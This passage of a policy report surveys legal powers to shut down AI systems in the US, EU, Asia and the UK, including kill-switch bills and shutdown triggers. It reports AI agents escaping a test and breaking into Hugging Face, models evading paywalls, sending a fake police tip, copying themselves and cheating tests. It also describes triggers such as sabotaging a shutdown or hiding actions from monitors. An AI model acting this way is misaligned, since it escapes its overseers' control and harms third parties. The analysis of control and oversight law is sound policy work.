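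The plaintiffs rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating state policy on safe AI development and unauthorised access to computers. Their main evidence includes the July attack on Hugging Face and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. They also cite a California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

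The groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's highest court accepted a similar theory in 2023, in a case involving an association of doctors. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such claims in 2024, which may be one reason the groups chose a state court.

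The request is unusually broad. A judge would have to define "more capable" clearly enough for engineers to know what the order forbids, which is hard because models often improve at one task while getting worse at another. The companies will probably argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose reporting over a ban. An order would also bind only the five defendants, so other developers could continue.

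By mid-November, no ruling had been reported. A ruling may take a while, judging by a similar request from Florida. The state sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

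In 2025 a Hawaii resident sought a restraining order to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated adequate safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than the courts, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That argument is stronger against a general ban than against a claim from a hospital whose records an AI agent has locked.

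### Constitutional limits

The president can't fill the gaps in these laws by declaring that the danger is urgent. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because no statute authorised the seizure. If no statute authorised an order to shut down an AI company, the order would face the same objection. Some judges might make an exception for an immediate threat to many lives, but the company's lawyers could not be sure of that when advising it whether to obey.

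The government must also give a company due process, which normally means notice and a hearing before the company loses the use of its property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it endangered the public. The law set a reasonably clear standard of danger, and a mine owner could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reasons and did not provide for a quick independent review. A shutdown law modelled on the mining statute would be easier to defend.

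The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a shutdown does not necessarily count as a taking. During the Second World War, the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The owners sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958, partly because the government had not taken over the mines or used them itself. A temporary order to stop a dangerous model looks similar. The government would be more likely to owe compensation if it used the Defense Production Act to fill a company's data center with its own work.

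Free speech is the least settled limit on these orders. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and people use AI models to write and to find information. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. An order to stop an agent from breaking into computers would probably survive a free-speech challenge, because it concerns the agent's actions rather than any opinion the agent expresses. An order that removed a general-purpose model from millions of users would be more vulnerable, especially if the company could show that officials wanted to punish it for its views.

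## What shutdown powers have been proposed in the United States?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on shutting down frontier AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By December 2026, Newsom was asking legislators for a stronger power than the bill contained, and members of Congress had written several bills of their own. None of these proposals had become law.

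### The bill Newsom vetoed

The 2024 bill, SB 1047, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training such a model.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all modified versions of it, so long as the developer controlled them. It therefore didn't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. The developer also had to write down in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The developer decided whether to shut a model down. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules and ask for an injunction, but no official could directly order a shutdown.

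Companies running very large computing clusters also had a separate duty to be able to shut down everything a customer was using to train or run models, but only if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The main federal bill does not require server owners to have this ability.

Several prominent California Democrats in Congress had raised concerns about the bill, according to The Hill. Newsom's veto message criticised the bill's scope but not its shutdown duty. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. His argument about size looks stronger now that models small enough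 to run on a consumer graphics card have copied themselves in tests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters were almost certainly not responding to it.

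The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It also covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to update both definitions and would then revise them every year. It would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's computer networks.

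Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, cutting its share of computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to carry out a shutdown, so companies could have to comply before the standards existed.

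#### What would count as an emergency

The department could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
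- it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during other structured testing.

The last item is so broad that a customer's agent dodging a paywall on its own initiative might technically count as a loss of control under the bill. Anthropic reported in October that its Claude models had evaded online paywalls and sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during internal testing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch' as AI models display* (2026). The order would still have to be proportionate, so officials could not reasonably shut down the whole model over a dodged paywall.

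In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have happened. Officials who learned that a model was about to attack a hospital would have to wait, unless the model had already hidden something, resisted a shutdown or pursued an unintended goal. A rogue agent would probably have done at least one of these, so the gap matters more when people misuse a model. If a criminal openly directs a model, the trigger may not be met until people have died or the damage has reached $100 million. The company could still suspend the criminal's account on its own authority.

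#### From the order to the appeal

The homeland security secretary would issue the order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to act "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, where possible tell users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, for example by audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

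A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

It also does not set an expiry date or explain what a company must do to have an order lifted. The company and the department would have to work out the conditions as they went along, as Anthropic and the government did in June.

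Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine would ruin a company that barely met the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $100 million a day could pay the fine and keep running, although the attorney general could also ask a court to make the company comply.

The bill also treats a violation caused by a technical defect as if it had not happened, provided the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might therefore face no penalty.

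The federal bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's ordinary deadline is also 15 days, but its law sets a shorter one for emergencies, and the federal bill does not.

#### What it leaves out

Perez thinks someone can halt an agent at six places, and of these the bill deals mainly with the model and access to it. A company that owns the servers has no duties unless it also offers the model to customers and earns enough from it, as a large cloud company might. Data center landlords, chip makers and utilities have no duties. So if a covered company refused to act, or if a copy had reached somebody else's machines, the bill would not let the department order the machines unplugged. The four required abilities also do not expressly include stopping a training run, which was part of a full shutdown under SB 1047.

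### Other bills in Congress

The Senate's closest equivalent is the AI Emergency Button Act, from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. Paul thought an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause delay.

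The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is aimed at organisations with agents on their networks. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, to publish ways to find agents, verify who built them, monitor them and cut off their access. The sponsors argue that a hospital or utility may not know how many agents are on its network or what they can reach, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. The guidelines would help with tools and credentials, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly leaves to others. But they would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site.

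Two broader bills contain a shutdown power. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would apply before any harm occurred and would cover work inside the laboratory. The SAFE AI Act is less developed. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 that includes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

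In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and could come only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. It would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. After what happened in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders hard to issue.

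A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was ready to regulate it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train or modify covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, during the pause. The pause does not appear to require companies to withdraw models already in service.

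### What California wants now

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. The order called together four experts to recommend changes to the law and to explore how companies and the state could make sure that someone can stop a dangerous model, but it did not itself create a power to shut anything down.

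California Governor Newsom released the results on November 18. Developers would have to prepare containment plans and have them verified, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backup for cases in which a company refuses to contain its system. The power would also cover cases in which the company is unable to. Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes the recommendations in more detail. Developers would draw up their plans with their cloud providers, and the plans would cover stopping training,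 disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. An order would stay in force while a company challenged it in court.

These plans are better suited to a real emergency than the AI Kill Switch Act because they involve the cloud companies and provide for testing the switch before it is needed. The federal bill requires an audit only after an order. California's deadline for reporting serious incidents would also fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

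| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Nobody directly; the developer decides | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | After a listed incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Nobody; the company decides | When the company chooses | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate |
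| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Not applicable | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House; revision outlined |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Private draft |
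| California's recommendations | The state | Emergency that the developer can't or won't contain | Legislation drafted |

### Could any of them have stopped the July incident?

Probably not, though some might have made OpenAI notice the danger sooner. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, but for weeks its staff did not understand what the agents were doing.

A more basic problem with the AI Kill Switch Act is that it may not cover the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes testing and covers systems offered to others. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents left their controlled environment, and that OpenAI's commercial products make it a covered company anyway. Both arguments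 are plausible, but an official would not want to rely on them during an emergency.

Testing should be excluded from the reporting requirement for a good reason. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and a company that had to report each time they succeeded might test less. Congress could keep that protection by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

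Even without the exclusion, a report filed on time could have reached the department too late. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due by August 4. Hugging Face had removed the intruders by July 13, and OpenAI shut down the last version of the model on July 29. If the department had instead acted on OpenAI's public statement of July 21, an order and an audit might have shortened the search for the remaining versions.

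Kennedy's bill would have left the decision with OpenAI, whose staff chose in June to let the test continue. The Stop Rogue AI Act's guidelines might have helped Hugging Face identify the agents' owner, if OpenAI had followed them for an internal test. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without that help.

SB 1047 might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covered models still in the laboratory, and it would have required OpenAI to write down in advance the conditions under which it would shut one down. If those conditions had included agents reaching the internet without permission, the warnings in May and June should have led OpenAI to end the test before the attack. But OpenAI would have written the conditions itself and could have left that one out.

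The FRONTIER Act's power also covers internal work, but an official probably would not have called an attempt to cheat on a test an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's outside reviewers look more useful. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a revised version would guarantee them a place inside the company, where they might have seen the agents' messages in May. California's recommendations likewise call for independent checks during training and testing. The state's shutdown power would probably have gone unused, since OpenAI began stopping the tests the day it understood what had happened. Anthropic's draft sets a threshold far above any harm the incident is known to have caused.

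### The arguments over a government switch

Under the House bill, officials would send a shutdown order and the company's staff would carry it out. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill would not create a central switch or give the government access to a developer's servers. This answers most of the objection that a switch for a popular model would attract hackers, because large developers can already withdraw their models and have to protect that capability whatever Congress does. An attacker could still forge an order, so companies would need a reliable way to verify orders. A direct government connection would be faster but much more dangerous if breached.

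Other critics worry that people will feel safe because a switch exists. According to FOX 13, Bill Gates has said that a kill switch is "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches that people control. These positions are compatible, since monitoring achieves little if nobody can act on an alert. The criticism applies more strongly to a law that requires companies to have a switch but doesn't require them to prove that it works.

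Kennedy's main worry is political. He wants no government in charge of the switch, and the June order against Anthropic is a good example of why. A president could use the power to punish a company, or to frighten it into changing what its model tells people. Supporters of the House bill can reply that the June order gave no reasons, and that a court might never have reviewed it. Their bill requires a particular kind of incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court. That would be an improvement, but the president can dismiss both the homeland security secretary and the director of CISA, and the broad definition of loss of control would give them plenty of discretion. The bill also leaves the export-control power in place, so a president could use that to avoid the bill's safeguards. Anthropic's draft deals with this by barring other agencies from suspending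 a model, but a suspension would have to wait for a judge.

None of the bills can recall an open-weight model. Al Bayan reports that, according to California's own report, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. Lieu told CNBC in August that closed models are the immediate problem because they are already breaking into other companies (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a fair reason to start with closed models, but it becomes less persuasive as open-weight models catch up. A strict law for closed models might also push some customers toward open ones.

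TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of how businesses that depend on a model would keep working after it was shut down. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill would not normally require that, because its revenue and computing thresholds exclude almost everyone except the largest AI companies. But the doctors' software might stop working if the model behind it were shut down. Moving customers to an earlier version of the model would prevent much of the harm, provided that version did not have the same fault. The bill only requires the department to consider mandating such a fallback, and it offers customers no compensation.

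### Prospects in Sacramento and Washington

Newsom wants California to act first. His administration has drafted legislation, and on November 23 he asked legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on December 7, and the state constitution normally bars them from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. To meet his deadline, they would have to waive the wait by a three-quarters vote in each house or meet in a special session. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026), so passage in 2027 is more realistic.

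A state shutdown order would also invite a legal challenge, because the servers and most of the users may be in other states. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, should control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. California has a practical advantage because some of the largest AI companies are based there, but Congress could remove part of that advantage. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would undercut much of California's plan, although these duties do not include shutdown orders. On November 19 Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but the bill text had not followed a week later.

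Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, when unfinished bills expire. In late November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. If it fails, Lieu can reintroduce it with more influence, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber in January.

Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If they all supported a shutdown bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Kennedy might be one of them if the company controlled the shutdown switch, but probably not if Homeland Security did.

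President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract that much support, though he is more confident that tighter controls on chip exports to China would. He also suggests putting the shutdown power in a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as one that funds the government, which a president would find harder to veto.

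## What shutdown powers exist in the EU, the UK and Asia?

The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China have laws that let or require someone to stop an AI system. Most of these laws either work too slowly for an emergency that unfolds in hours or stop a service but leave the system behind it running. The UK has no such law, but an MP has proposed a power to shut down whole data centers.

### A survey of forty instruments

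Perez surveyed forty instruments, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies, whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services. He left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and bans on particular outputs, such as deepfakes. He looked for three kinds of binding requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build systems that someone can stop. He did not count provisions for cutting off a single user.

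Seven of the forty contain such a requirement: the EU AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a California law on labelling AI output. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws apply to a running system. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of it. California's law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's labels, but the system keeps running for everyone else. None of the forty covers servers, chips or the power supply.

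Perez's count makes stopping powers look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty instruments are US state laws on companion chatbots, and twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of them non-binding. Without those twelve, and with the chatbot laws counted as one, seven of sixteen instruments contain a binding stop. His finding that only three reach a running system doesn't depend on how many others he counted.

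Japan's 2025 AI law includes no power to halt a system, and Taiwan's AI law sets out principles. India and Singapore had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

### The EU's separate levers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or running a water supply. The Act provides four ways to stop an AI system, and different people control each of them:

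- **The built-in stop (Article 14).** The system's provider, usually the company that made it, must let a human overseer interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".
- **Suspension by the user (Article 26(5)).** The deployer, the organisation using the system, must suspend its use on having reason to think the system presents a risk.
- **Market surveillance (Articles 79 to 83).** National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system.
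- **Withdrawal of a model (Article 93(1)(c)).** The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most chatbots and agents, to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Suppose a French water company uses an AI agent to control its pumps. A German firm sells the agent, which relies on an American company's general-purpose model. The agent starts exceeding pressure limits, and pipes begin to burst. If all these provisions applied, the response would go roughly as follows.

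| Who acts | What they can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The water company's overseer | Press the stop control | At once, if the overseer notices |
| The water company | Suspend its use of the agent and inform the German firm and the French authority | Without undue delay |
| The German firm | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the agent, and inform its other customers | Immediately, once it has reason to think the agent breaches the Act |
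| The French authority | Investigate, order the firm to act, and restrict or recall the agent if the firm doesn't | The firm gets up to 15 working days after the order |
| The European Commission | Require the American company to restrict, withdraw or recall its model | No fixed deadline |

The water company can end the immediate danger within minutes. Everyone else in the table mainly protects other users of the agent or the model. The German firm must also report the incident to the authority within two working days if the damage to the water supply is serious and irreversible, ten if someone has died, and 15 in other serious cases. The longest deadline, three weeks, is far longer than a capable agent may need to copy itself.

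No public authority may press the stop button itself. But the French authority can have a running system recalled, and the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that customers already have. The authority can act against a high-risk system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with every rule. Missing documentation can also lead to a recall. The required documents must include an assessment of the human oversight measures, so an authority could act against a company that had never documented how anyone would stop its system.

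Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which these parties must inform one another but not the order in which they should act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The Act also doesn't define a safe state. Halting the water company's pumps might leave a city without water, so a safe stop there probably means handing control to staff or to an older program.

Responsibility can also move to a company that doesn't control the servers. If the water company substantially modifies the agent, it may legally become the provider, even if the agent still runs on the German firm's servers. The German firm would then owe the water company cooperation and technical access.

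The Commission's power carries the heaviest fines. The Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists loss of control among the risks to manage. Developers that sign it promise to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are unacceptable.

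A fine may not be enough if the developer and its servers are outside the EU. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, it is unclear how the Act's powers would work when an AI system runs abroad but does harm inside the EU.

### Which EU powers apply today

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most systems, including those that run water supplies, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the AI Act doesn't yet require the German firm to build a stop control or the water company to suspend a dangerous agent. Other laws, such as those on product safety, may still require both to act.

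The postponement does not cover the Commission's power over general-purpose models, which it has been able to back with fines since August 2026. National authorities gained their powers at the same time, but they can't yet enforce the high-risk duties. The EU's most usable power today is therefore the Commission's power over models, but using it to stop one agent would affect every customer of the model that agent runs on.

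### South Korea and Vietnam

In 2020, South Korea wrote an "emergency shutdown" into Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can request that a developer, provider or user shut down an AI system when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. On paper, this is the quickest public power in the survey, since the official does not have to investigate first or wait for someone to be hurt.

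Its weakness is that many officials can use it but none is responsible for doing so. Two agencies might send requests to different companies, or each might assume that the other was handling the emergency. The request can go to the developer, the company offering the service, a user or another agency, and the law doesn't specify which should act. The science minister can describe what a shutdown function should include, but can only recommend that companies build one. A company could therefore receive a binding request to use a shutdown function it does not have. The power would not cover an AI agent that was only stealing money.

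South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds little that would help in an emergency. The science minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties only after an investigation. Complying with the order may mean taking a system out of service. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The law mentions the older act's emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to carry it out.

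Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on March 1, 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he studied. After a serious incident, the developer and provider must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Organisations and people using the system must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can also order a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting to see whether the company acts.

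The law gives officials an explicit but temporary power to act early against existing systems. Companies have until March 2027 to make these systems comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, the authorities may request that a company suspend or end the operation of an existing system if it poses a risk of serious harm. For new systems, the main shutdown power applies only once a serious incident occurs.

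### China's powers over services

China's rules give regulators clear authority over companies, but the rules are mainly meant to control information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for example by retraining the model. Regulators usually begin with warnings, public criticism and a deadline for corrections. They can order the company to suspend its service if it refuses to make the corrections or the circumstances are serious.

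Rules on AI that imitates human companions, in force since July 15, 2026, come closer to an emergency power. A provider that finds a major security threat in its service must limit the service's functions or stop providing it. The provider must also keep the relevant records, and Perez identifies this as the only requirement in the forty instruments that even partly addresses what to preserve during a stop. Regulators can suspend new registrations or, in serious cases, order the service to close. Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $28,000), which would matter much less to a large company than losing its service.

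A suspension stops customers from using the service but does not require the company to shut down the model behind it. Chinese officials have broader powers over networks. The Cybersecurity Law lets them temporarily restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Before that law existed, the government cut most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009. The government could presumably isolate a data center much faster than officials who had to find a legal basis first.

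### The UK proposal to shut down data centers

In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates British rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. He worked on it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including seven from Labour and two from the Conservatives. Sobel argued that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike.

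UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations giving a secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system it runs. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised an important computer network, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The powers would apply whether the AI was acting on its own or under someone's direction.

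The regulations would require data centers used to train or run AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, set up secure communication channels with the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. Failure to meet these duties would be a crime.

These duties address much of what makes a power cutoff impractical in the United States. The regulations could, for example, require a switch that also disconnects batteries and generators, and the exercises would test whether it worked.

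The minister would have to report any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The amendment also includes a second set of powers, which ministers could use when they believed that an operator had broken its duties or was about to. These include closing the premises and turning off systems. Only this second set comes with a right to written notice and a right to challenge the requirements in the High Court, which could cancel or change them, add new ones or order compensation. To challenge an ordinary shutdown order, the operator would have to rely on general public law.

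Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would receive as much notice as possible before a shutdown. But the proposal's text requires notice only as soon as reasonably practicable, and refers to notice of the action *taken*, so it could come after the shutdown. Allowing this is sensible in an emergency, because advance notice could give an AI agent time to copy itself.

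The larger problem is that the amendment covers an AI system only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to companies that provide essential services. The agents in a test like OpenAI's in July would probably not qualify, because they were not available to the public. An agent that one firm ran on leased machines to extort hospitals would probably not qualify either. As drafted, the power would not apply until a system was in wide or essential use and had already contributed to a compromise, although ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said it would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

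### The government's response and the bill's progress

The government did not endorse the amendment, according to Computer Weekly. The Commons debated it with many others on June 16 and then sent the bill to the House of Lords (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The clause evidently did not make it into the bill, because members of the Lords were again calling for an AI kill switch in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British companies also need to depend less on foreign technology. A British order could shut down a data center in Britain, but many of the AI systems that British companies use run abroad.

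Ministers proposed broader national security powers of their own. Amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister order companies that provide essential services to stop using a supplier's product, or to remove, disable or modify it. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally consult the company and the supplier first, but could skip this for national security reasons.

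With this power, a minister could make a hospital or an electricity company disconnect a dangerous AI agent, but the agent would keep running for other customers. A separate power in clause 43 of the bill lets a minister give a regulated company directions about risks to its own systems. Because the bill also regulates data centers, a minister might be able to use it to make one disconnect a tenant. That would give the government some of what Sobel wanted, but not the equipment or the drills. Using clause 43 would also require a risk to national security, which an agent that was only defrauding businesses might not pose.

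On October 12, after the summer's incidents, the UK government announced that it would consider strengthening the bill against AI risks and ways to report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The UK's cybersecurity centre and its AI Security Institute were also working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents.

A week later, ministers proposed a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. These powers could help officials recognise a dangerous system sooner, but inspecting a system is different from being able to shut it down. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on October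 26, during the bill's last substantive stage in the Lords. The Commons must also approve the Lords' changes before the bill can become law, and further regulations would need to supply many of the details.

### Powers British ministers already have

The Export Control Act 2002 resembles the US law behind the June order against Anthropic. It could restrict the transfer of a British AI system abroad, but according to Mondaq it would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home.

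The UK's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the communications regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service if the minister reasonably believes this is necessary to protect public safety or national security. Unlike the US president's power over wire communications, this power doesn't require a war or the threat of one. Ministers could use it to cut off a data center's network connections if they knew which companies supplied them. But an order against a whole carrier could disconnect many unrelated customers.

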